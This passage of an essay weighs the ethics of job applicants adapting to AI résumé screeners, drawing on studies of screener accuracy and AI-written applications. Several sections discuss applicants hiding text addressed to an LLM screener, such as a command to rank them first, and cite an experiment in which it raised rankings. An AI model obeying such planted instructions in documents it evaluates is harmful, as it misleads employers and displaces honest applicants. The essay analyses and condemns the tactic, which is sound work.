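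*Does the act offer evidence, or does it bypass the evaluation?* The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", caring only about whether they work. A command to rank someone first is a lever, since it gives the employer no reason to agree. This test comes closest to explaining what is wrong with such commands, including visible ones. Its weakness is that some acts do neither. An interview suit is hardly evidence of anything, but it doesn't bypass the evaluation. An invented degree is false evidence, but it is evaluated in the normal way.

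*Does it concern something relevant to the job?* Irrelevant material can distract an assessor from what matters, but what counts as relevant depends on who decides. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) discusses law schools that offer golf lessons to students, often women, who might otherwise miss out on networking on golf courses. In its hypothetical example, a law firm favours golfers because golf is a sign of a privileged background. A very good law student from a poor family takes lessons, gets on well with a partner over golf, and is hired.

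Golf is irrelevant to practising law, so the student fails the relevance test, but few people would say that the student did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues explain this by adding society as a third party to the usual model of an applicant and an evaluator. They ask separately whether a candidate passes, whether passing serves the evaluator's interests, and whether it serves society's. The golf student passes and would make a good lawyer, which serves society, but isn't the kind of person the firm was looking for. A weak candidate who gets in by lying about their experience also passes against the firm's wishes, but serves nobody else's interests either. A model with only two parties makes these candidates look alike. (Lying about one's experience is also the opposite of irrelevant, so the relevance test fails to catch it.)

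One test is whether the attempt breaks a rule the applicant knew. Sport has detailed rules about which ways of winning are acceptable, so athletes may train as hard as they like but can't take banned drugs. Such rules are fair to rivals, because everyone knows what the others may do, and in hiring they spare applicants from having to guess at an employer's private opinions. But few hiring processes have rules this detailed, and many employers don't even tell applicants when they may use AI. An employer that has never heard of hidden text won't have banned it, and the lack of a ban doesn't make an applicant who uses it innocent.

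*Could everyone do it without destroying the signal?* If every applicant hid a command to rank them first, the employer would learn nothing from the ranking. In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, the advantage nearly disappeared once most candidates used one. Grade inflation is a slower version of the same problem. Laufer and colleagues cite research on 200 US colleges and universities in which As rose from 15% of grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009, which makes it harder to tell who did exceptionally well. But some signals should be destroyed. If everyone learned golf, the law firm could no longer use it to detect a privileged upbringing. Even the forecasting course fails this test if its certificate is useful only as a sign of being organised, though studying for it isn't wrong.

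### Applying the tests to the planner

The table applies the six tests to the planner's eight options. "Yes" always counts in the planner's favour. The table assumes the company has asked applicants for accurate information but has set no other rules.

| Act | True? | Acceptable in full view? | Offers evidence? | Relevant to the job? | Within known rules? | Could everyone do it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
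| Taking a forecasting course | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Legitimate |
| Writing "workforce scheduling" for "rota planning" | If the terms match | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the terms match | Yes | Legitimate if the terms match |
| Simplifying the layout | Yes | Yes | Makes it readable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| Having an LLM rewrite the prose | If the planner checks it | Yes | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Yes | Depends on the job | Legitimate unless the writing itself is under assessment |
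| Claiming to be more analytical than they think they are | The planner doubts it | Yes | Weak | Perhaps | Doubtful | No | Mild deception if the planner thinks it is false |
| Listing SQL they barely know | In a thin sense | Yes | Weak | Yes | Doubtful | No | Deceptive if meant to suggest competence |
| Hiding a list of true skills | Yes | Usually not | Yes, but only to the software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually manipulation, but less serious than a false claim |
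| Hiding text addressed to the screener | Neither true nor false | No | No | No | Yes | No | Manipulation |

The number of tests an attempt passes is a poor measure of whether it is wrong. The hidden list of skills passes more of them than the LLM rewrite, which is usually harmless. Truth, full view and evidence matter most, because each identifies a way of deceiving the employer or bypassing the evaluation. Relevance and the effect of everyone doing the same are often more useful for judging the employer's choice of signal than the applicant's conduct. An otherwise innocent act can be unfair to applicants who obey a known rule against it, but the absence of a rule excuses very little, as the last row shows.

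The verdict on the LLM rewrite is provisional, since employers have different rules and want to learn different things from an applicant's prose.

### Skills that are hidden but true

The best defence of the hidden list is that it makes the screener more accurate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) defines gaming as behaviour that makes people appear more eligible than they are, and argues that a strategic response which corrects an algorithm's mistake can benefit society. If the screener has overlooked the planner's real skills, the hidden list corrects such a mistake. Noggle's account can support the same conclusion, because the planner is trying to move the company towards a true belief about their skills rather than lead it astray.

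But the planner is also trying to mislead the recruiter about the document. The recruiter assumes the score is based on the page they can see, and the planner needs them to keep assuming it. The recruiter then can't question the planner about the hidden skills or notice that one of them looks doubtful. If the recruiter discovers the list, they can't tell whether it is any more truthful than someone else's.

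If the planner hides the skills because they would look like a desperate string of keywords, the planner is concealing something the recruiter might hold against the planner. If the planner hides them to get around a two-page limit, the planner is evading a restriction that other applicants have accepted. Without a reason like these, the planner could have listed the skills openly. Hiding real skills still misleads the company about what its software assessed, though it is less bad than inventing a skill because it doesn't mislead the company about what the planner can do.

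An applicant can manipulate a screener without gaming it, by supplying true evidence but deceiving the employer about how it arrived.

Invisible text isn't wrong in itself. Some files contain image descriptions for blind readers that sighted people don't normally see, and an employer might provide a keyword field that goes only to the software. Nobody in either case is trying to hide anything from the employer, and a true list of skills in that field would be honest.

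### Exaggeration in plain sight

Calling oneself an "outstanding" scheduler is less deceptive than claiming ten years' experience when one has six. Nobody knows exactly what makes a scheduler outstanding, recruiters have read the word hundreds of times, and such puffery deceives very few people when everyone discounts it. Theology of Work Project's *There May Be Exceptions to Truth Telling in the Workplace* similarly argues that most reasonable consumers see through puffery in advertising and don't expect a fully accurate picture.

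Boasting is harmless when readers know that it's conventional and discount it, but an employer can't assume that its screening software will do so. In Baxi and colleagues' tests, unsupported self-praise raised a candidate's ranking a lot with one LLM and hardly at all with another.

Not every boast is manipulation. A planner who writes "outstanding" because people usually do on résumés is talking to the employer in the ordinary way, and it is the employer's job to choose software that can handle it. If the planner adds the word *only* because they have heard that it raises scores, they are gaming the screener, but the recruiter can still see the boast and ignore it. I wouldn't call this manipulation unless the planner also believes the description is false. A visible command is worse, because it doesn't describe the applicant and makes sense only as an attempt to stop the software from doing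 what the employer set it up to do.

With exaggerated facts, the reader's expectations can change what a claim means. Suppose everyone in logistics lists SQL after using it twice, and every recruiter knows this. Then "SQL" on a résumé means roughly "has used SQL", and the planner tells the truth by including it. An applicant who has used SQL but leaves it out would make recruiters think they never had. But the planner can't be sure the company reads the word this way, and could easily write "basic SQL" instead. A planner who keeps the ambiguity because it is useful has little ground to blame the reader for misunderstanding.

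That solution doesn't work on a form that accepts only yes or no. The planner can honestly say yes to "Have you used SQL?" but not to "Are you proficient in SQL?" If the form just says "SQL?", the honest approach is to answer the question the employer most likely meant, even though the planner may not get the job as a result.

### Answers shaded towards a guess

Suppose the planner describes themselves as more analytical because they expect an AI assessor, as many people did in Goergen and colleagues' experiments. On a 7-point scale, they choose 6 instead of their usual 5. This is hard to call a lie, because no fact about the planner makes 5 correct and 6 false. Most people could defend either number by thinking of different days at work.

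Whether choosing 6 is manipulative depends on what the planner believes. If they think 5 and 6 are equally fair, choosing 6 is like wearing a suit to an interview. If they are convinced that 5 is right and choose 6 to make the company think otherwise, they are trying to create a belief they consider false. On Noggle's account that is manipulation, even if the planner is too modest and 6 is more accurate. The wrong is small when the difference is one point on a vague scale. It grows with the distance between the answer and the planner's real opinion, and with how clearly the form asks for candid answers.

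Whether applicants are guessing what the job requires or what the software rewards affects how useful their answers are, but it has little to do with honesty. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) list the ability to identify what an interview is meant to measure among the skills that may help people fake successfully. A planner who thinks they are disorganised but claims to be organised because the job requires it is at least as deceptive as one who claims to be analytical because the software supposedly rewards it.

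Truthful emphasis is a harder case. The planner might really be analytical, think this is irrelevant to the job, and stress it because a machine is screening the application. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for good democratic persuasion under which people may appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. The planner fails that standard, but it seems too strict for job applications. Applicants often have to satisfy criteria they think are silly, and the employer decides what to look for. As long as the planner's self-description is accurate, the planner can let the employer decide whether it matters.

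The planner is still trying to deceive the company if they lie but guess wrong about what it wants. For example, they might claim to be less creative than they think they are, and lose points because the company wanted creative people.

### A wrong act and a blameworthy applicant

Whether an act is wrong and how much blame the person who did it deserves are separate questions. Laufer and colleagues imagine a runner who breaks a world record on a track that turns out to be springier than the rules allow. The record shouldn't stand, but the organisers commissioned the track, and the runner did nothing wrong. An applicant who downloads a template without knowing it contains hidden text is in a similar position. The file misleads the employer, so the employer can fairly ignore the hidden text and score the application again, but it has no grounds for calling the applicant dishonest.

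On Noggle's account, the template user hasn't manipulated anyone, because manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray. Other philosophers require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want the other person to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Her standard seems to fit an applicant who pays a résumé service that promises to "beat the AI" and takes care not to ask how. The fraud law described earlier also covers more than outright lying, because it applies to people who know that what they are saying *might* be misleading.

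Kate Manne argues that people can manipulate others without consciously meaning to. Her example is a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who have neglected her, and makes them feel guilty without quite admitting to herself that this is the point. Some applicants may shade their answers on personality tests in a similar way. An applicant can dwell on the times they enjoyed working with spreadsheets and become sincerely convinced that they are a 6. That applicant deserves less blame than someone who thinks 5 is right and puts 6 anyway, though the employer receives the same answer from both.

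People can also deserve blame for acts that have no effect. If the parser drops a hidden command before the LLM receives it, nobody loses a place in the ranking, but the applicant still tried to cheat and failed through luck.

An applicant's circumstances can also reduce the blame for manipulation, though they don't make it honest. The encyclopedia notes that manipulation can tempt people who have little power and no other effective way to get what they want. Someone who has been out of work for a year and follows bad advice from a forum deserves more sympathy than a well-paid executive who does the same thing to get a slightly better job. A *justification*, by contrast, would make the act permissible, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Wanting a job rarely justifies manipulation, though a serious fault in the screener might be a better reason.

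Employers usually see only an applicant's file, which leaves out most of what determines blame. Noggle points out that judging whether someone acted manipulatively requires knowing what they believed, what they thought the other person ought to believe, and what effect they expected to have. People can sometimes work this out about their friends, but seldom about strangers. Noggle therefore recommends encouraging people to feel guilty about their own manipulation rather than setting up a system to punish it. This approach is probably too lenient for an invented degree, which an employer can check with one phone call, but it is much more persuasive for an answer of 6 that should have been a 5.

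## Does an opaque or inaccurate screener excuse gaming it?

The recruiter Deepali Vyas doesn't blame applicants who hide commands in their résumés. In a column excerpted in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), Vyas blames employers instead, because their systems favour applicants who "know how to talk to machines" over those who would be good at the job. The full case for an excuse has four premises:

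1. The employer keeps the screener's criteria secret.
2. The screener is bad at identifying who can do the job.
3. Refusing to game it means rejection.
4. Rejected applicants have no way to appeal.

One could conclude that gaming such a screener is permissible or, more modestly, that it is still wrong but applicants who do it deserve little blame.

### How accurate are LLM screeners?

To test accuracy, Castleman and colleagues used 186 job descriptions to build pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other. Nine LLMs could pick either candidate or abstain. The table shows how often four of them picked the more qualified candidate. The ranges cover two sets of résumés, each written by a different LLM, and the last two columns average over gaps of one, two and three qualifications.

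| LLM | One qualification apart | Three apart | Nurse practitioner jobs | Real résumés from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 74% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 59% | 43% |

Most failures were abstentions. They made up 93% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors, so it probably chose the weaker candidate in fewer than 1% of even the closest pairs. Abstaining does little harm if a person then reads both résumés, but many real systems have to pick one. When two candidates had the same qualifications but different demographic signals, most models picked one of them more than 10% of the time instead of treating them as tied, sometimes citing better formatting when the formats were similar.

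These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger, newer ones generally did better, so the best current models are probably more accurate. But the newer LLMs that Roy and colleagues tested also made serious mistakes. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from each résumé, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the gaps and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. MiniMax-M3 lowered one software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, yet still shortlisted the engineer every time it was asked for a pass-or-fail decision. Such a mistake helps underqualified applicants and may crowd the shortlist, but it isn't an error about a qualified applicant that the applicant could correct.

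An applicant has a better complaint if the result depends on how they present their qualifications. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested this with 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. They produced up to five versions of each résumé: bullet points, a wordier version, continuous paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with typical file-conversion errors. Software checked that the facts stayed the same. Six small, freely downloadable LLMs scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared candidates' scores in pairs. Changing both résumés in the same way altered the result of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

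Those percentages include changes from a tie to a narrow lead, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified. But even if the result changed for every equal pair, the most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, must also have changed its result for about one in eight of the unequal pairs. In a breakdown for another model, conversion errors changed the most results, at 47%. All six models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so an employer with a better model may have much less of this problem.

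A résumé's assessment also depends on which model judges it. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLM judges did not agree on a final judgment for 39% of résumés. The study used several judges because human recruiters also disagree, so applicants can't count on consistent treatment from people either.

None of these studies tracks applicants after they are hired. A screener can apply a job posting's requirements perfectly even when those requirements are the wrong ones. In *Decision Traces*, Shafiq (2026) compared the skill keywords of 10,765 insurance agents with their later sales. After a strict correction for the number of tests, none of the 3,597 keywords with enough data predicted success, and 30 predicted failure. Agents with insurance experience reached the company's sales threshold less often than those without it (28.0% compared with 33.7%).

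Insurance experience may still be useful, because the data cover only people the insurer hired, and someone hired without it probably had another strength that made up for it. Shafiq's company also sells a competing way to score candidates. Its results were weak on one measure, as agents with high scores and none of the usual keywords reached the threshold 33.7% of the time, only about one percentage point above average.

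Some evidence on outcomes favours AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment research, describes a randomised trial by Jabarian and Henkel whose main comparison of AI and human voice interviewers covered 53,660 applications. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and job starts and retention for at least a month rose by 18%. The researchers found no meaningful difference in productivity where they had data on it. The trial involved one provider and one family of jobs, and an interview gathers information that is unavailable to a résumé screener.

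Only some screeners, therefore, are bad at measuring whether applicants suit the job. Weak models and crude keyword filters probably reject many good people, while the best LLMs reliably recognise clear differences in qualifications. Applicants usually can't tell which kind they face, and the secrecy they object to leaves them little basis for claiming that the test is inaccurate. They may still have evidence about their own case, for instance if an online form filled in automatically from their résumé leaves out a job.

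### Secrecy, rejection and appeal

Secrecy alone is a fairly weak excuse for gaming a screener. Examiners keep their questions secret, and nobody thinks this entitles students to cheat. But students usually know the syllabus, while many applicants don't know whether the employer is testing their experience, writing or personality.

Sax and Wang (2025) note in *From threat to opportunity* that technology companies often defend secrecy as a precaution against gaming. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, cited by Laufer and colleagues, object that this defence assumes the decision-maker's interests match society's. An employer might have a good reason to hide the exact weights in its scoring formula, but hiding the fact that it scores personality at all is harder to justify.

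Applicants usually don't have to game a screener to avoid rejection. Someone who refuses to make their résumé readable to software may well lose the job before anyone opens the file. But someone who only refuses to hide text is doing what about 99% of applicants on hireEZ did, and employers regularly hire from that group. Honesty may lower their ranking by a place or two, or more if the employer's software is easily fooled. That can matter a great deal, but it leaves rejection far from certain.

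The lack of an appeal is a separate grievance that would remain even if screeners were much more accurate. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US jobseekers to make eight choices between hypothetical hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants and differed in other ways, such as whether a human would review a rejection. Offering human review made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and the error rate barely affected this preference.

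These were choices on a screen, and people can want an appeal without being owed one. Participants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in such an error-prone system, which would hide any extra value they placed on correcting errors. Still, the result suggests that an employer can't answer the complaint just by buying a better model.

Whether an applicant can appeal depends partly on the law. As Wang and colleagues explain, the EU's data protection regulation restricts some decisions made by software alone and lets the people affected request human intervention and challenge the result. New York City requires a bias audit and a notice about how to request an alternative process, but doesn't require employers to provide that process. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain recruitment systems, though the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into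 Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. An applicant who hid a command when they could have asked for human review has a much weaker excuse than one who had no way to appeal.

### What a bad test permits

Suppose the logistics company's screener is secret, inaccurate and impossible to appeal, and it rejects the hospital planner for having no scheduling experience. The planner has six years of it, so their complaint is legitimate. The remedy is for the company to learn about those six years, which the planner can achieve by writing "workforce scheduling" or simplifying the layout. Inventing experience in demand forecasting is not part of that remedy, because the screener correctly found none.

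The case is harder when a planner can't get the software to recognise their real experience and invents a skill to reach the score they deserve. But applicants are poor judges of what they deserve, and anyone who wrongly believes the software has underrated them could offer the same excuse. Correcting a specific fact is safer because the employer can check it.

The company's faults may justify a complaint, but they also don't entitle the planner to an unfair advantage over other applicants. If the company interviews ten people and the planner gets in with a hidden command, the planner displaces someone who faced the same bad test and probably didn't cheat.

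The planner's excuse rests on facts about the company, so every other applicant could use it too. If they all hid commands, nearly all the advantage of doing so would vanish, as it did in Baxi and colleagues' experiment. The screener would become more accurate, however, if they all fixed layouts that the software misread.

Some applicants would say they only want to catch up with rivals who already cheat. That is reasonable when most people use the tactic, but when hidden text appears in about 1% of résumés, someone who adds it is trying to get ahead.

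Gaming a test is easier to justify when the test is unjust than when it is inaccurate. An employer has no right to know whether applicants plan to have children, and many people would think it justified to lie if asked. Laufer and colleagues argue that gaming may be ethically justifiable when an evaluator hasn't designed the rules in good faith. In their example, a law firm uses golf to find applicants from privileged families, and a student who takes golf lessons frustrates an aim that the firm shouldn't have.

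That example supports less than it seems to, because the golf student really learns to play and the firm can see everything that influences its decision. Even if lying about having children were justified, that wouldn't make it acceptable to invent a law degree. Laufer and colleagues also warn that an institution with a hidden agenda can blame its results on the ordinary difficulty of measuring people, and they suggest that pursuing such an agenda might itself be manipulation. An applicant who sees only a rejection email has little chance of telling whether the employer is biased or incompetent.

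Three of the planner's eight options need no excuse: the forecasting course, the simpler layout and the matching job term. The LLM rewrite also needs no excuse, unless the employer is assessing the writing itself.

The excuse is strongest when the hidden text lists skills the planner really has. If the planner has seen the software drop those skills from a plainly written résumé, and nobody at the company will correct the mistake, adding them in hidden text is a last resort. It still misleads the recruiter about what the software read, but the planner deserves little blame. Few applicants are in this position, because most can list their skills in visible text.

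The screener's flaws slightly excuse the planner's claim to be more analytical than they think they are. An employer that asks people to rate themselves on a vague scale, and won't say what it wants, should expect them to guess. The flaws also help excuse claiming SQL on a form that accepts only yes or no, but not on a résumé, where the planner can write "basic SQL".

A screener's opacity or inaccuracy doesn't excuse adding text addressed to the screener. A command to rank the planner first doesn't correct any error about the planner, and it would work equally well for an applicant whom the screener had judged without error.

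### Who gets to call it gaming?

Researchers who study websites and social media have questioned whether an organisation that ranks content should also decide what counts as gaming its rankings. Malte Ziewitz's 2019 study examined search engine optimisation (SEO) consultants in the UK, who help websites appear higher in search results. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, explains the study's opening case. In 2011, links from irrelevant pages helped the retailer JC Penney rise in Google's results, and Google lowered its ranking after finding out.

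Ziewitz argues that such cases make gaming look simpler than it is. Google wants websites to make themselves easy to find but penalises them for trying too hard, so consultants have to work out where the boundary is. Ziewitz calls this "ethical work" and thinks it is a normal part of dealing with any system that scores people. Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them isn't, and whether a struggling small business should get more leeway than JC Penney.

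A grey area doesn't make every tactic acceptable, and people in search marketing knew this. The *SEO Code of Ethics*, a page archived from an industry website in 2004, complains that practitioners commonly use a "whatever it takes" excuse to bend the rules.

Petre, Duffy and Hund (2019), in *'Gaming the System'*, are more critical of the companies. Rutgers University's *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* summarises their argument that the rules reflect the platforms' power and commercial interests more than any coherent idea of manipulation. They call it "platform paternalism" when companies pose as neutral umpires while serving their own business interests, and they want a wider range of content creators to have a say in the rules. Petre told AdExchanger that in the usual story, "users are seen as the deviants".

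*The Algorithm Game* (2018), a law review article by Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, describes gaming as a cycle in which people respond to an algorithm, its owner changes it, and they respond again. On this view, it makes little sense to judge an applicant's moves without also judging the employer's. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) notes that how much students game tutoring software seems to depend substantially on the software's design rather than on the students. A badly designed screener may likewise lead many ordinary people to game it.

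These criticisms apply to hiring in that an employer's disapproval shouldn't settle whether an applicant gamed the screener. If a keyword filter misses "rota planning", the employer might accuse an applicant with that experience of gaming the filter by changing the term, when the edit only corrects for the filter's mistake.

But the applicant's disapproval of the employer shouldn't settle the question either. Whether an applicant has the skills they claim doesn't depend on who wrote the rules. Hiring also differs from social media because most employers want to hire someone who can do the job, and honest applicants who can do it share that interest. When someone gets past the screener with a hidden command, those applicants lose along with the employer. And the person who games a system isn't always the weaker party, as the JC Penney case shows.

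### Following bad advice, and selling it

Many applicants who adapt to a screener are following advice. They are less to blame if the advice is widely shared and gives them good reason to think the tactic is honest. For example, someone who reads on several careers pages that they should use the posting's terms, and slightly overstates their experience by doing so, has made an understandable mistake.

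Advice to hide text is different because an applicant who follows it knows that the recruiter isn't supposed to see the text. The popularity of this advice suggests that people believe the trick works, but it isn't evidence that the trick is fair.

Applicants can also be wrong about how common a trick is. A jobseeker who reads that 41% of others have hidden text in their résumés, as Greenhouse's survey reported, may sincerely think that honest people are falling behind. That belief makes hiding text more forgivable, even though counts of actual résumés suggest the belief is false. It is less of an excuse for someone who has also read a university careers page advising against hidden text.

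People who sell advice on gaming screeners often deserve more blame than those who follow it. Sax and Wang describe companies that sell help with beating algorithms, a business model they call "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". A résumé service that hides text in its customers' files does so knowingly and repeatedly, without the excuse of being desperate for a job. If it doesn't tell its customers, it wrongs them as well as the employers, because a recruiter who finds the text will probably reject the applicant and never hear of the service. Similarly, when Google banned the SEO consultancy Traffic Power from its index, it also banned the firm's clients, according to the blog of Google's Matt Cutts.

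Companies that sell résumé tools also profit from applicants' fear of AI screening. Two of the highest estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring came from such companies. Even without recommending anything dishonest, a company like this can make applicants think that an ordinary résumé has no chance.

A forum user who shares a tip for free, believing it helps people in the same position, deserves much less blame than a company that charges for it. They still bear some responsibility if they recommend hiding text, since they can see as well as anyone whom it deceives. Blaming an adviser doesn't necessarily make the applicant less to blame, because a customer who asked for a hidden command and the service that supplied it can both be fully to blame.

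## Is an application written with AI a form of gaming, and can employers tell?

An LLM rewrite of the planner's prose is hard to judge because it can make true facts easier to find or just make the planner sound better. Research on online freelance markets supports both possibilities. In one large experiment, software that corrected people's writing got more of them hired, with no sign that employers regretted it. Two studies of another site found that employers could learn much less from carefully tailored applications once an LLM could write them.

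### Writing help that made résumés clearer

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million people joining an online labour market. Half of them, chosen at random, got a tool that underlined mistakes in their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site, and suggested corrections. The tool also commented on tone and word choice, but it couldn't write a profile from scratch. Employers hired people in this group 8% more often and paid them 10% higher wages.

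The researchers describe two possible explanations. On the "clarity view", good writing helps an employer see what an applicant can do. On the "signaling view", good writing is itself evidence of ability, so a tool that repairs bad writing hides useful information from the employer. If the signaling view were right, employers should have been disappointed with the workers they hired from the group with the tool. An earlier version of the paper, by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), reports that employers privately rated those workers 8.84 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.835 for workers from the other group.

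The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the people hired from the first group would have found work anyway. With an 8% increase, only about 7% of the group's hires were due to the tool. If those extra hires had each been a full point worse, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07, which is within the margin of error of 0.1. Van Inwegen and colleagues are more confident, calculating that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the extra hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse, but this is hard to reconcile with that margin.

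The experiment also couldn't measure how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants. But the tool mainly improved the profiles of the weakest writers, and it did so by removing errors, which fits the clarity view.

### Tailored letters that lost their value

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers name a price for each job and write a short proposal. The researchers had an LLM grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had clearly read the posting and understood the task. Criteria about the specific job counted double, but a proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit on those criteria. Scores ran from 0 to 18.

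Before the release of ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, a standard deviation was worth $14.85. Because scores had also become more spread out, the value of each point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

Employers had good reason to value these proposals before LLMs. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the posting and replying, but those who took longer wrote more specific proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took workers longer scored slightly lower. In the 2024 data, a high score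 no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from the months around the same tool's launch. Only workers on certain paid plans had access, and employers couldn't see who used it. The researchers compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch, and estimated that using the tool raised a letter's overlap with the job posting by 1.31 standard deviations. Access also seemed to make employers about 5% more likely to contact a worker, but this result didn't hold up under stricter checks.

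The effect on the market was clearer. After the launch, the link between how closely a letter matched the posting and whether the employer got in touch weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest probably came from ChatGPT, but others must have come from people who still wrote their own letters and now got less credit for doing so. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which favours people who already have a record on the site.

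Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and who loses by modeling the market as it was before LLMs, then simulating it with written proposals removed as a source of information. Employers in the simulation hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to charge more, so when they can't show why they are worth it, they lose jobs to cheaper rivals. Reputation and other visible details don't help much, because they account for only about 3% of the differences in ability that the model finds. Wages fall by 5%, and employers end up about as well off as before because they pay less for worse work.

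Nobody has observed these changes. In the real data, a better proposal was still worth $14.85, so the collapse by 2024 was less complete than the one in the simulation. The model also infers workers' ability partly from the effort they put into their proposals, so the people it rates most able are bound to lose when employers can no longer see that effort. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or in wages in the months after the tool's launch, but who got the jobs could still have changed, and employers may have partly relied on reputation instead of the letters.

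### Why both findings can be right

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal ability, even if it is useless in itself, as long as it is easier for able people than for others. Education is the classic example, but a tailored cover letter can work the same way. Suppose someone who knows workforce scheduling can write a letter specific to the logistics job in 10 minutes, while someone who doesn't would need 40 minutes to look everything up and write it. If the better chance of an interview is worth 20 minutes of work, only the first person writes one, and the employer can take a specific letter as a sign that the applicant knows scheduling. Once an LLM can write the letter for either of them in a minute, both send one, and it no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

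Correcting a garbled sentence is different, because the employer was trying to understand the sentence, not measure the effort behind it. So writing help gives employers more information when they are struggling to find the facts, and less when they are judging effort.

The studies differed in both respects. In the first experiment, workers wrote short general profiles with a tool that only made suggestions, and employers in 2021 had little reason to distrust good prose. On Freelancer.com, workers wrote a new letter for each job, an LLM could write the whole letter, and many employers had presumably heard of ChatGPT. The studies also measured different things. A tool can help each user while making the whole pool of applicants harder to judge, and an experiment that follows individual users will mainly detect the help.

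In experiments on hiring and startup investment, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*) found that giving applicants ChatGPT made employers and investors 4% to 9% less accurate overall, but more accurate about people from non-English-speaking countries. They attribute this to how much AI changes experts' writing compared with non-experts'. Suppose a recruiter would give an expert's letter 7 out of 10 and a non-expert's 4. If ChatGPT lifts both to 8, the recruiter can no longer tell them apart. But if the expert writes poor English, both letters might start at 4. ChatGPT could turn the expert's detailed notes into an 8, while the non-expert has less to give it and gets a 5, so the recruiter can now see a difference that the expert's English was hiding.

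Help from an LLM doesn't always make writing clearer, though. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 Dutch university students write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies in spring 2024. About half could use ChatGPT, and recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing which students had used it. The letters written with ChatGPT had over a third fewer errors, but they used longer words and were harder to read. Their overall grades were 0.22 standard deviations higher, which is only weakly significant in a study this small. The weakest letters improved most, so the grades were a less reliable measure of who wrote well.

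Most of the improvement was in the openings and closings, while the recruiters cared more about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. Students also asked ChatGPT for help explaining why they wanted the job, but it didn't help much. Recruiters were not detectably more likely to want to interview students who had used ChatGPT, but a study of 137 students could easily have missed a modest effect. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so a newer LLM might well write more convincingly about motivation.

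### Which AI-written applications are gaming

Whether an AI-written application is gaming depends on what the employer is trying to learn from it. A résumé mostly reports facts, and an LLM can reword them without changing them.

Employers often judge an applicant's interest from the cover letter. Suppose the planner has never looked into the logistics company, and an LLM writes a thoughtful paragraph about its new warehouses. The paragraph may be true, but the employer will take it as evidence that the planner researched the company. This is gaming, because it raises the planner's chances without giving true evidence about the planner. Another applicant who has followed the company for years might use an LLM to save half an hour and send exactly the same paragraph. The employer would be right about this applicant, but couldn't tell the two apart from the text.

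The first planner hasn't necessarily manipulated the company. A cover letter makes no claim about how long it took to write, and applicants never promised to show their interest through the effort of writing one. Employers lose a useful clue if they can no longer infer effort from a polished letter, but each applicant who contributed to that loss may have told the truth. It becomes manipulation if the planner claims to have admired the company for years but only heard of it this week.

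That can happen without the applicant deciding to lie. The Freelancer.com tool produces a complete letter at the click of a button, and workers sent over 75% of its letters within a minute. One letter that Cui and colleagues reproduce assures the employer that the proposed solution "works on the demo site". The worker may have tested it, but someone who sends such a sentence without checking is making a claim they have no basis for. Blaming the LLM is a poor defence, because reading the letter would have taken less than a minute.

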